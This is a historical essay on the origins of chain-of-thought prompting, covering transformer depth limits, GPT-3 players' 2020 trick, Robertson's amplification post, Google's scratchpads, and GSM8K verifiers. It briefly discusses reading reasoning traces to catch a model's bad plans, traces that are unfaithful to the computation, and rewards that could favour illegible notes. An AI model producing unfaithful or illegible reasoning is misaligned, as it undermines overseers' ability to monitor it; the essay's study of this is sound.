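# Origins of chain-of-thought prompting and the safety interest in legible reasoning

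## What chain of thought is, and how safety work could have advanced it

A chain of thought (CoT) is the series of intermediate steps, usually in ordinary language, that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked to multiply two numbers can give the product immediately or write out the long multiplication first. Models usually do better on mathematics, programming and other tasks where each step depends on the last if they write out the steps. Companies now train models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, is a well-known example.

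AI safety researchers care about the same text because people can read it. If a model plans in English, a person or a second model may be able to catch a bad plan before it is carried out. This only works if the text reflects the computation behind the answer, and it may not. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that a written trace can let people inspect part of a process without being a faithful record of it. The two interests together raise the historical question of whether people who wanted readable reasoning helped bring about the models that reason at length, or whether companies would have built much the same models without them.

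### One token at a time

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how they produce text. The model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it, and a small network then processes each position separately. The model uses the top layer's numbers at the last position to pick one new token, then appends that token to the text and repeats the whole procedure.

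Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so every token gets the same number of consecutive stages of computation, whether it is the word "the" or the first digit of the answer to a hard multiplication problem. Longer text requires more total arithmetic, because attention has more positions to cover, but the number of stages stays the same. Each layer can use only what the layers beneath it have produced, so the model cannot complete a long enough chain of dependent operations in one pass.

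Writing out intermediate results gets around this. Each result becomes part of the input, so the next pass can process it through every layer, starting from the first. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, calls the output a working memory, which models like GPT-3 need because they carry no other running state from one token to the next. He guesses that they don't use it unprompted because people seldom show their work in the text that models learn to imitate.

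### One multiplication, two ways

To multiply 62 by 79 on paper, a person starts with the units column, which gives 2 × 9 = 18, so they write 8 and carry 1. The tens column gives 6 × 9 + 2 × 7 + 1 = 69, so they write 9 and carry 6. The hundreds column gives 6 × 7 + 6 = 48, so the answer is 4898.

A model that answers directly, one digit per token, has to start from the other end. It prints 4 and then 8, and the 8 is right only if the model has already carried the 6, which in turn depends on the products to the right. All of that has to happen inside the network before the second digit appears. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the general rule. Number the digits of the two factors, *a* and *b*, from the right, starting at 0, and write *r* for the carry. Then digit *k* of the product is

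$$c_k = \Big(\sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}\Big) \bmod 10$$

and the carry $r_{k-1}$ contains the effects of every column further right.

With steps, the model can write this instead:

```
 9 × 62 = 558
70 × 62 = 4340
558 + 4340 = 4898
```

Each line is a short operation, and the last one takes its inputs from the lines above.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) measured how well small open models multiply without writing out the steps. They gave each model bare multiplication problems and allowed ten tokens for each answer. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of two-digit by two-digit problems right, 2.6% of three-by-three and 0.8% of three-by-four. Wrong answers were often close. Those from another model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by 1.1% on average, so it got the size of the number about right but the digits wrong. Larger commercial systems do better, and often use a calculator for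 large calculations.

Writing steps does not guarantee a right answer. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B worked out 62 × 79 by writing both partial products correctly, but then added them up to 4858. After further training, it wrote the correct answer, 4898. The steps also have to be small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that got its single-digit products and zeros right but scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, where its format required it to add as many as nine numbers on a single line.

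A transformer can learn to multiply without writing out the steps. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer model on four-digit by four-digit problems. Trained only on questions and answers, it got under 1% right, and a twelve-layer model did no better. They then trained the small model on written steps, removing them a few at a time until none were left, and it got 100% right while writing only the answer. Two layers were therefore enough for the computation, but ordinary training got stuck on the middle digits and never found it. So for multiplication, written steps help a model learn at least as much as they help it get around a hard limit on computation.

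### The arithmetic of reliability

Gwern offers a toy model of why steps help. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and no later step repairs a mistake, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. Five steps all succeed about 59% of the time if each is 90% reliable, and about 95% of the time if each is 99% reliable. The gap widens quickly as the task gets longer.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | Steps before overall success falls to half |
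|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | about 7 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | about 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws attention to the last column. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest manageable task ten times longer, although the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

Each written step adds another chance to fail, but working in steps can still be more accurate than answering directly. Gemma got only 2.6% of three-by-three multiplications right when it answered directly. A five-step route would succeed 3.1% of the time even if each step had only a 50% chance of being right. Steps help when each is much easier than the whole problem. A model that often fails the easy steps gains little from them, which is how Gwern explains why small models of the GPT-3 era saw little benefit.

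The formula *pⁿ* simplifies how real chains behave. Later steps build on earlier ones, so an early error tends to spread, as Cai and colleagues stress. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* notes that step accuracy changes over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) fitted an independent-steps formula to the accuracy of reasoning models on counting tasks and found a close match (R² of about 0.94), but warned that a good fit does not establish that the steps fail independently.

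### What theory has proved

Theorists ask which problems a transformer of fixed depth could solve at any input length with ideal weights. Without written steps, transformers in the standard theoretical models can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit with a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates can solve these problems, however long the input. Multiplication is in TC⁰, which fits with what Bai and colleagues found.

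Most theorists believe that tracking a long series of changes, such as working out where each of five cups ends up after many shuffles, lies outside TC⁰. When Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers on this task, accuracy without written steps was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Only the models that wrote down the intermediate arrangements solved it well. Their main theorem is that a fixed-depth transformer with *T* written steps can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can.

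Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the length of the chain affects which problems a transformer can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the chain adds very little power. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed set of states. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, have since shown that longer chains keep adding power. For any reasonable limit of *r* steps that is at least as large as the input length, raising the limit to *r*^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, lets transformers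 solve new problems.

These theorems use simplified versions of attention, and some depend on unproven conjectures. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating such results to real trained models is a central challenge for the field.

The proofs also don't require the steps to be in a form a person could read. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyses models that gain extra serial steps by repeating internal computation, with no text in between. The need for serial computation therefore explains why models benefit from more steps, but not why the steps are legible, which is the property safety researchers want.

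### Prompting and training

One of the two ways to get a model to write steps is prompting, which changes the input but not the model's weights. The user includes either a few worked examples (few-shot prompting) or just an instruction (zero-shot prompting). *Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small demonstration in which a model answered 299 × 89 with 26,911 when the prompt had no worked method, and with the correct 26,611 when it had one. The model got one of three such problems right without the method and all three with it, though a test this small is only an illustration.

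Training changes the weights so that the model writes steps without a special prompt. The model can learn to copy worked solutions, or it can learn by reinforcement, where it attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models first trained on multiplication problems, only some of which (10% or 25% in certain runs) included the working. When these models always chose the most likely next token, they got almost nothing right. Reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to 100%. The ability was already present in a minority of the models' possible outputs, and the reward made it the default.

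The difference matters for assigning credit. Someone who finds a good prompt shows that a model can do something, but turning that ability into a reasoning model takes a training method, a source of reward and a lot of computing power. The person who found the prompt may have supplied none of these.

### Capability research and alignment research

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, and alignment research aims to make them do what people intend. One paper can serve both aims. Process supervision, for example, gives a model feedback on each reasoning step. Cai and colleagues list it among the remedies for errors that spread along a chain, where the goal is to get more answers right. An alignment researcher may want the same method because it rewards reasoning that a person has checked. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* mixes papers on raising test scores with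 papers on whether models hide their reasoning in a single long reading list, and the two kinds would be hard to separate.

### Four routes, and the counterfactual test

Safety work could have advanced reasoning systems by inventing the idea, supplying a technique, providing money or staff, or giving the work legitimacy. Each would leave different evidence.

Crediting safety researchers with the idea would take dated documents in which they propose written reasoning before others do, and evidence that those documents influenced the people who built the systems, such as a citation, an acknowledgement, or a team member's recollection. Their being first would also matter less if others were about to have the same idea. By Gwern's account, users of GPT-3 found the trick in July 2020, and the open research collective EleutherAI and several academic groups later "rediscovered" it. If those rediscoveries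 were independent, no single inventor was indispensable. But Gwern also reports that enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, so some later groups may have heard of it second-hand, which would make the rediscoveries weaker evidence that others would have found it on their own.

A technique's contribution is easier to trace, at least when the developer publishes its training recipe, because readers can check whether the recipe includes the technique. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures how much worse the system gets, provides stronger evidence. But even a large drop in performance doesn't show whether another method available at the time would have done the same job.

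Grants, payrolls and author lists can show where a project's money and people came from. It is harder to work out what would have happened without them. If a researcher joins a company out of concern about safety and ends up improving its reasoning models, her effect on those models is the difference between her work and that of whoever would otherwise have had the job.

Legitimacy is the least clear of the ways safety work could have contributed. Safety arguments could have made long written reasoning look responsible, leading a company to invest more in it or release it sooner. A launch announcement that praises readable reasoning is poor evidence of this, because the company may have added the praise after making the decision. Internal records from the time, or testimony from the decision-makers that the safety arguments changed their minds, would be much better evidence.

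All four depend on comparing what happened with what would have happened without the action. The difference is the action's counterfactual contribution. Motive explains why somebody acted, but not what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a researcher publishes a prompting method because she wants to inspect how models reason, and a rival group interested only in test scores would have published it three months later. She has then advanced capability by three months, however sincere she was. For chain of thought, there is some reason to expect short gaps like this, since anyone who tries a few multiplications with and without written steps can see the benefit, whether or not they are interested in safety.

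Models can gain serial steps without writing anything a person can read, so safety researchers might have influenced whether reasoning models reasoned in legible text even if they didn't affect when those models arrived. Evidence that they affected the timing doesn't show that they also affected the form of the reasoning, so each case needs checking for both.

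## GPT-3 players who asked for steps, 2020–2021

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to a limited group of users in mid-2020, many other people first tried the model through AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types what their character says or does and a language model writes what happens next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, later used the same format for its own project. AI Dungeon's paid "Dragon" mode ran on GPT-3. Players could type anything, and some gave the model arithmetic problems.

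GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong when players asked only for the answer. Players and early users of OpenAI's own interface could get the right answer by setting up a scene in which a fictional character worked through the problem one step at a time. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* dates this method to July 2020. Some people posted their results on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a thread in which players talk to Holo, a "wise wolf" from a Japanese fantasy series, and a screenshot of arithmetic in a scene with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. It also lists two posts from 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid, and one from the same year by blixt, who had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

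The character probably helped GPT-3 produce written steps. Such steps are rare in most of the text GPT-3 learned from, but they are a natural way to continue a scene in which one person explains a sum to another. One 4chan poster similarly reasoned that a model based on human language would give sensible answers only to people who talked to it like a person, according to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of a later magazine article. No account of the episode attributes a safety motive to the players.

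### Adding up a list in two windows

The same month, Zachary Robertson (2020) posted *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. The post included transcripts of his AI Dungeon sessions, in which he used plain questions and answers instead of a fictional character. He called his idea unoriginal but knew of no earlier implementation.

Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers recursively, by removing the first number, adding it to a running total and repeating with the rest. He first asked the model how to break up the task, a stage he called "factoring". Its first plan started from an empty list. When he asked how anyone could take an item from an empty list, the model replied that the program would crash. It then suggested keeping a running total, but also splitting the list in half. Robertson objected that the halves would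 still grow with the list, and steered the conversation back to removing one number at a time.

In the second stage, "amplification", he had GPT-3 carry out the parts. He ran two separate sessions, or instances, in different browser tabs. The first instance took a list and returned its first number (the head) and the remaining numbers (the tail). The second took the running total and the head and returned their sum. Robertson passed the results between them. His full run went like this:

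| List given to the first instance | Head | Tail | Reply from the second instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 plus 9 is 9 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4, 5 | 9 plus 3 is 12 |
| 4, 5 | 4 | 5 | 12 plus 4 is 16 |
| 5 | 5 | (none given) | 16 plus 5 is 21 |

The total is right, but Robertson had to help. Twice the game's reply wasn't an answer, and he had it generate another. After the last number, the first instance should have returned an empty list but instead produced a stray remark about how nice it was to see other people's programs, so Robertson had to know when to stop.

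Robertson corrected wrong sums in the conversation. When the second instance gave 0 plus 4 as 5, he told it that it was off by one, and on the next try it answered 4. The model had more trouble with larger numbers. In one session he asked for 455 plus 38 and told the model that it had forgotten to carry. It answered 483 and wrote that it had remembered to carry this time. Robertson explained that 8 plus 5 is 13, so the answer should be 493. The model then gave correct answers to two sums that needed carrying, 278 + 56 = 334 and 245 + 76 = 321, but gave 115 + 23 as 1241. These corrections changed only the prompt, not GPT-3's weights.

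Robertson's method is better described as related to chain of thought than as an example of it. He split the task into separate requests, each with a short direct answer, and combined the answers himself. When GPT-3 plays a character who explains a calculation, it writes all the steps in one continuous reply, so later steps can draw on all the earlier ones.

### Where "amplification" came from

Iterated amplification is a proposal by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to copies of the current model. The developer then trains a new model to imitate the combined result, and the cycle repeats with the new model.

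Robertson's post resembles Christiano's scheme in method as well as name. Robertson split a question into parts, gave the parts to copies of a model, and called the result amplification. He posted this on a forum where Christiano's work had many readers. At least one commenter seems to have made the connection, proposing "a sort of distillation step" in which GPT-3 would turn the amplified procedure into code. Distillation is the usual name for the training half of Christiano's scheme.

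Yet Robertson doesn't mention Christiano or alignment in the text of the post, and he describes his aim as amplifying GPT-3's capabilities. In the slides for a talk he gave that September, *GPT3* (2020), he lists breaking up questions, which he calls "chaining", as one of three prompting techniques. The theory he offers there is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers an expert's goals from the expert's behaviour, and he doesn't mention iterated amplification.

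He probably took the vocabulary from Christiano, and perhaps the idea of using several copies, but neither document establishes this. He used at most half of the proposal. He trained nothing, and he was not trying to supervise a system more capable than he was.

Even if the link were definite, alignment research would deserve only a small share of the credit, because players with no such theory found the more direct trick in the same month. Robertson's post doesn't seem to have spread the safety case for written steps. In the comments, people discussed programming tools, a possible start-up and how to get better results from the game. Robertson said he was hopeful about prompting copies of GPT-3 to check output, but nobody suggested reading a model's steps to find out what it intended.

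### Delaying the verdict

Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell described the trick in a 2021 academic paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They explained that a model that has to answer in the very next token can do only as much computation as a single pass through its layers allows. A person taking a test would first restate the question, rule out some of the choices or work something out on scratch paper. Reynolds and McDonell therefore recommended prompts that get the model to write out its working before it answers.

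They also proposed a general opening, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which saves the user from writing a worked example for each kind of problem. They showed it on simple arithmetic but did not measure its performance across a set of test problems. They wanted the model to delay its verdict so that it would get more answers right, and they did not mention supervision. Their explanation of why this helps is close to the one that theorists later made precise, and was published the year before Google's researchers named chain-of-thought prompting.

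### Noticing an effect and measuring it

A screenshot of GPT-3 solving a long multiplication is good evidence that it can solve one, because luck rarely produces both a correct four-digit product and correct working. As Gwern put it, "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

It is poor evidence of how often the method works, because people choose which attempts to post. AI Dungeon made this worse by letting players discard a reply and ask for another. If a model gets a problem right with probability *p*, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* independent tries is

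$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A method that works one time in ten will produce at least one success in ten tries about 65% of the time. One commenter on Robertson's post recommended asking a question, generating replies until a good one appeared, keeping it in the text as an example, and repeating this about three times. That may well improve later answers, but the successes along the way can't be used to measure how well the method works.

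Two readers of Robertson's post had trouble reproducing his results, though he was fairly confident that any patient person with a spare hour could. One pasted his opening question into Dragon mode and got a suggestion to use a function called "recursive_sum()", followed by increasingly confused replies. The other suspected that the game ran a weaker version of GPT-3 than OpenAI's own interface. Robertson answered that the first commenter might have given up too quickly, and that getting his exact results would require copying his sessions. A third commenter worried that the most popular demonstrations would be those in which the human's contribution was hardest to see, but thought there was only a little of that here.

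Measuring the effect requires fixing the prompts in advance, running the same problems with and without written steps, and counting the failures. Hobbyists sometimes recorded scores. One 2020 entry in Gwern's directory, by Brockman, has "69% Dev" in its title, apparently a score on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. But the title doesn't include a score for a plain prompt on the same questions, so the figure is little help in judging what the extra text contributed.

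### Who was first

In April 2026, Alex Reisner brought the players to a wider audience with an article in *The Atlantic*, "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'". He described AI companies as "just copying a trick" that 4chan gamers came up with in 2020. Lara Translate's summary is more cautious, placing the players among the first people to see chain of thought in action.

Players were getting worked solutions out of GPT-3 about eighteen months before Google's paper of January 2022. It is less clear that 4chan deserves all the credit, since Gwern also names early users of OpenAI's interface, and it is unclear from the records which of them came first. Ling and colleagues had already trained a model in 2017 to write out steps in ordinary language for algebra problems. The GPT-3 users found that a large model would do this on request, with no extra training.

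There is little evidence that Google's researchers copied the trick. They could have picked it up from enthusiasts' discussions or from Gwern's page about GPT-3, where he featured it, but no one has produced a document or a recollection showing that they did. Robertson is unlikely to have passed it on, since by Lara Translate's account he remembered little about the discovery by 2026. The description "just copying" also omits the training that turns a prompting trick into a reasoning model.

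According to Virtual Uncle's blog post *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google's Research Team Did*, people with archived screenshots challenged the paper, and Google "quietly revised" it to soften a claim to be first. This account can be partly checked against the paper's two versions.

The first version of *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), dated 28 January 2022, compares its method with earlier work that had trained models to produce steps. It describes the method as "the first to use a prompting-based approach" to show that off-the-shelf language models of sufficient scale can reason. The related-work section of a later version, prepared for the NeurIPS conference, omits this sentence. It credits Ling and colleagues with pioneering the use of written steps for maths problems, and presents the paper's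 method as a combination of two existing ideas, written rationales and few-shot prompting.

So the sentence did disappear from its original place, but the rest of the story lacks support. Virtual Uncle shows none of the alleged complaints and misdates Robertson's post by about a year. By then Wei and colleagues had rewritten the whole section and added new models and tests, so they may have cut the sentence in ordinary revision or at a reviewer's request. In their acknowledgements they thank Sid Maxwell for reporting a mistake in their error analysis, but they thank no one for a correction about who came first. If they were responding to the players, they didn't credit them, and the later version's references include neither Gwern nor Robertson. The references do include Reynolds and McDonell, but in the main text of both versions Wei and colleagues cite them only on how much results vary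 with the prompt, not for the advice to delay the verdict.

The deleted sentence was false if "show" meant being the first to prompt a model into reasoning it hadn't been trained to do. Reynolds and McDonell's paper alone disproves that claim. The sentence is much easier to defend if "show" meant "measure", because Wei and colleagues ran the same problems with and without written steps on models of several sizes. The players' screenshots, Robertson's transcripts and Reynolds and McDonell's arithmetic example did not include that comparison.

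## Google's scratchpads, 2021

Three years before GPT-3, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, were training neural networks to write out their working. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) trained a network to answer five-option algebra questions like those in the GMAT, a business school entrance test. They collected 34,202 questions with written explanations, or rationales, and paid crowdworkers to write about 70,000 more.

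They used rationales mainly to make the learning problem manageable. Too many possible calculations could connect a question to its answer for the network to search them all, but a rationale gives intermediate results along the way. For example, to find the probability that two cards drawn from a pack of 52 are both kings, the rationale first gives the number of ways to draw any two cards, 1326, then the number of ways to draw two kings, 6, and then the answer, 6/1326 = 1/221. The network wrote the words itself but could call operations such as addition or "choose" to work out the numbers, so it only had to find a short calculation for each result.

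The model got 36.4% of the 250 test questions right, mostly those that took only one or two operations. Standard networks that wrote rationales but couldn't call these operations scored about 20%, the same as guessing, so networks of that period needed a way to carry out each step as well as a place to write it.

Ling and colleagues also valued the rationales because people could read them. Some earlier systems chose an answer first and justified it afterwards. This network wrote its rationale before choosing, which they said made the rationale "a more faithful representation of the steps used in computing the answer". Order alone doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a network can write a sound derivation and then choose an answer without using it. Researchers trying to raise test scores were already interested in faithfulness in 2017, but they didn't connect it with controlling a dangerous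 system.

### School mathematics and verifiers

In October 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that became a standard test for language models. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, cited Ling's dataset but complained that many of its problems followed templates and that its explanations were poor. For GSM8K, contractors wrote the problems and explained the solutions in their own words. Each solution takes two to eight steps.

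Cobbe and colleagues ran one direct test of whether writing out the steps helps. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got 20.6% of problems right when they trained it to write the full solution before the answer, compared with 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer.

Their main interest was the verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. They built it in three stages:

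1. They trained a model, the generator, on the written solutions.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and they labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They trained the verifier to predict those labels.

On a new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the most promising. With the verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that generated only one solution per problem. OpenAI reported in its announcement that a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a sample of problems, while its system scored 55%.

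This is outcome supervision, meaning training feedback based only on whether the final answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that it rewards some flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. They found that accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more solutions, up to 400, and then fell. They suggested that a larger pool was more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

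They presented verifiers as an alternative to ever larger models. From their results with ordinary training, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, though they called the extrapolation naive. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a verifier. That model was trained on a large set of problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5, and its result shows how much better data can improve performance without a larger model. It doesn't directly refute the earlier estimate, which assumed only the GSM8K training set.

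OpenAI's stated goal was "more general AI". It preferred solutions in ordinary language because people could interpret them more easily and because the method would carry over to other subjects. Cobbe and colleagues also hoped that the data would "shed light on the properties of large language models' internal monologues". GPT-3 enthusiasts had used a similar phrase, and the acknowledgements thank Leo Gao, a co-founder of EleutherAI, for feedback on the paper, so the team may have known about the enthusiasts' trick. But it didn't need the trick to arrive at written solutions, because Ling's dataset already contained them.

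### Models that could write programs but not run them

The scratchpad came out of research on code. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., August 2021) tested how well Google's models could write short Python programs and predict what a given program would output. The models predicted outputs badly, even for programs that solved tasks they could write correct programs for themselves. Maxwell Nye, an MIT doctoral student visiting Google, ran the prediction experiments. His thesis, *Search and Representation in Program Synthesis*, is about systems that write programs from examples or descriptions.

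Nye then led the follow-up, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), which argued that the models failed partly because they had to produce the result in a single pass. Other researchers had designed new kinds of network that could compute for longer on harder problems. Nye and colleagues instead kept the ordinary transformer and changed the task, so that the model wrote intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before its answer.

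For 29 + 57, the scratchpad looks like this:

```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
```

The first line restates the problem, with "C" for the carry. The spaces make each digit a separate token. To write the second line, the model adds 9 and 7, puts the 6 after the comma and records a carry of 1. It then adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8. In the last line, it puts the final carry, 0, in front of the result. Markers show where the scratchpad starts and ends. After the scratchpad, the model gives its answer, 86.

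The model therefore has to learn a small routine and repeat it. On each line, it uses the line above to find the last remaining digit of each number, add them to the carry, copy what is left and extend the result. Nye and colleagues also expected small errors to build up less, because the model has to write a definite digit at each step instead of passing on a slightly wrong internal value.

### What the scratchpad improved

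For addition, the researchers trained models of between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 examples with numbers of up to eight digits. They report the results only as graphs. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could do the task, while even the largest model without one failed. On longer numbers, of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one improved with size.

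Training with a scratchpad also gave models more information, which might have explained the gain. To check, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to add with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. This gave no significant benefit over training them to answer directly from the start. To get the gain, the models had to write the steps when they answered, at least with this training method. Bai and colleagues later showed that a model can learn to multiply without writing the steps if they are removed a few at a time during training.

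The second task was to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The scratchpad gives the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) before the total, 5. The third task was to predict the output of Python programs. Its scratchpad is a trace, which lists each line of code in the order it runs and the value of every variable after that line runs.

| Task | How the model learned it | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
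|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 4 examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Training on 10,000 examples | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple artificial programs | 3 examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Simple artificial programs | Training on 400 programs | 20% | 41.5% |
| Programs written by people | Training on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Programs written by people | The same, plus 17,000 programs written by the model | 5.1% | 17.3% |
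| Programs written by people | The same, plus two large outside datasets | not tested | 26.6% |

For the programs written by people, a task counted as solved only if the model got all three test inputs right. With just 374 training tasks, the scratchpad did worse on this measure than answering directly. Nye and colleagues got more data by having the model write new programs, then running them in Python and recording the traces. The new programs didn't have to solve the original tasks, because running a wrong program still produces a correct trace.

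The best result, 26.6%, isn't a fair measure of what the scratchpad contributed, because the direct-answer model never trained on the two outside datasets. When both methods used the same expanded data, the scratchpad model scored 17.3% and the direct-answer model scored 5.1%. The direct-answer model did better with less data, so the gap between each method's best result on the first two training sets is smaller, 17.3% to 10.3%.

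Two rows of the table show results from few-shot prompting, with no training on the task. The 26.5% depends on lenient scoring, because the model kept giving the final variable the wrong name and would have scored about zero under the original rule. The polynomial result did not depend on lenient scoring. Nye and colleagues had therefore measured the effect of worked steps in a prompt on an off-the-shelf model two months before Google's chain-of-thought paper. This weakens that paper's original claim to be first, even if the claim was only about measurement. However, Nye's tests covered arithmetic and code, not questions in everyday language. The later team had a direct link to this work through Maarten Bosma, who co-wrote both papers.

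### Right answers from wrong traces

Python can produce the correct trace of any program, so Nye and colleagues could check every step automatically, which nobody can do for reasoning in ordinary English.

The model trained on only 374 tasks predicted the right output for 24.6% of individual test inputs, but only 6.7% of its traces were entirely correct. Nearly three-quarters of its right answers therefore followed a trace with at least one mistake. For the best model, the figures were 46.0% and 41.9%, so about one in eleven of its right answers followed a flawed trace. These results show that a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are correct, particularly in a poorly trained model. Some of the mistakes may have been trivial, and they don't prove that the model ignored what it had written.

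A later replication also found that some correct outputs came with incorrect steps. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained a newer 8-billion-parameter model on far more traces and tested it on short Python functions. The model got 78.7% of outputs right with a scratchpad and 49.3% without one, but only 75.5% of the scratchpad runs had both a correct output and correct steps.

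### Where scratchpads failed

The length of the traces was the most immediate problem. Google's model could write at most 512 tokens, and a trace repeats every variable after every line, so a short loop can fill that space. Nye and colleagues left out any test task whose trace didn't fit, which reduced the 500 available tasks to 212. The scores for human-written programs therefore apply only to programs that finish quickly.

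A larger limit helps only up to a point, because the full history becomes unwieldy. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had their model keep only the current state of the program and replace it at each step. The model could then follow some runs of up to 14,000 steps.

Models also had trouble applying a routine to problems longer than those they had trained on. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper that shares several authors with *Show Your Work*, called the earlier addition results "modest". The team tested models on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. A model can solve this by reading from left to right and noting "odd" or "even" after each digit. Models trained to use such a scratchpad did almost perfectly on familiar lengths but failed on longer strings,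 making mistakes even in the first few steps, which should have been no harder than before. Anil and colleagues attributed most of the failure to the extra digits, which distracted the model from the one it needed. Putting scratchpad examples in a large model's prompt worked much better on long problems than training did.

The scratchpad's format also mattered, and someone had to design it for each kind of problem. In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* (2022), Akyürek and Akyürek found that a digit-by-digit scratchpad did no better than plain examples when a version of GPT-3 did ordinary addition. GPT-3 doesn't split numbers into single digits, so it had probably learned some other method. When they put commas between the digits, plain examples failed and the scratchpad helped a lot. Most of that benefit disappeared if the scratchpad left out the written digits and carries.

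After Google's model was trained to trace programs, it solved 54% of tasks that required writing them, compared with 62% for the original model. Nye and colleagues took this as a sign that the training had not completely disrupted the model's other abilities. Developers have continued to train models on traces. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), Code World Model, released in 2025, was the first model with public weights to be trained this way at large scale.

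### The stated motive

Nye and colleagues wanted models that "*understand* code as well as write it". They listed program synthesis, program analysis and interactive tools for programmers among the possible uses. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) added to the abstract of a workshop version that scratchpads help "even when we care only about the final result".

*Show Your Work* does not appeal to AI safety, oversight or interpretability. The closest it comes is the last of four advantages it lists for scratchpads, that "examining a model's scratchpad output can help us identify common errors". The researchers used what they found to debug and improve the scratchpad's format, but they don't suggest reading a scratchpad to find out what a model intends. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced a safety project on written reasoning within days of the paper, too late to have prompted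 these experiments.

The paper doesn't cite Ling, Cobbe or the GPT-3 players. Nye and colleagues instead placed their work among attempts, dating back to at least 2014, to get neural networks to execute programs. They may still have known of the others' work, but they had their own reason to try written steps.

As a next step, Nye and colleagues also proposed that a model could learn its own scratchpads by reinforcement instead of copying ones that people had designed. The reward for right answers would shrink as the scratchpad got longer. Such a reward would favour short notes that work, whether or not anyone else could read them, a side effect they didn't discuss.

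## Chain-of-thought prompting and "Let's think step by step", 2022

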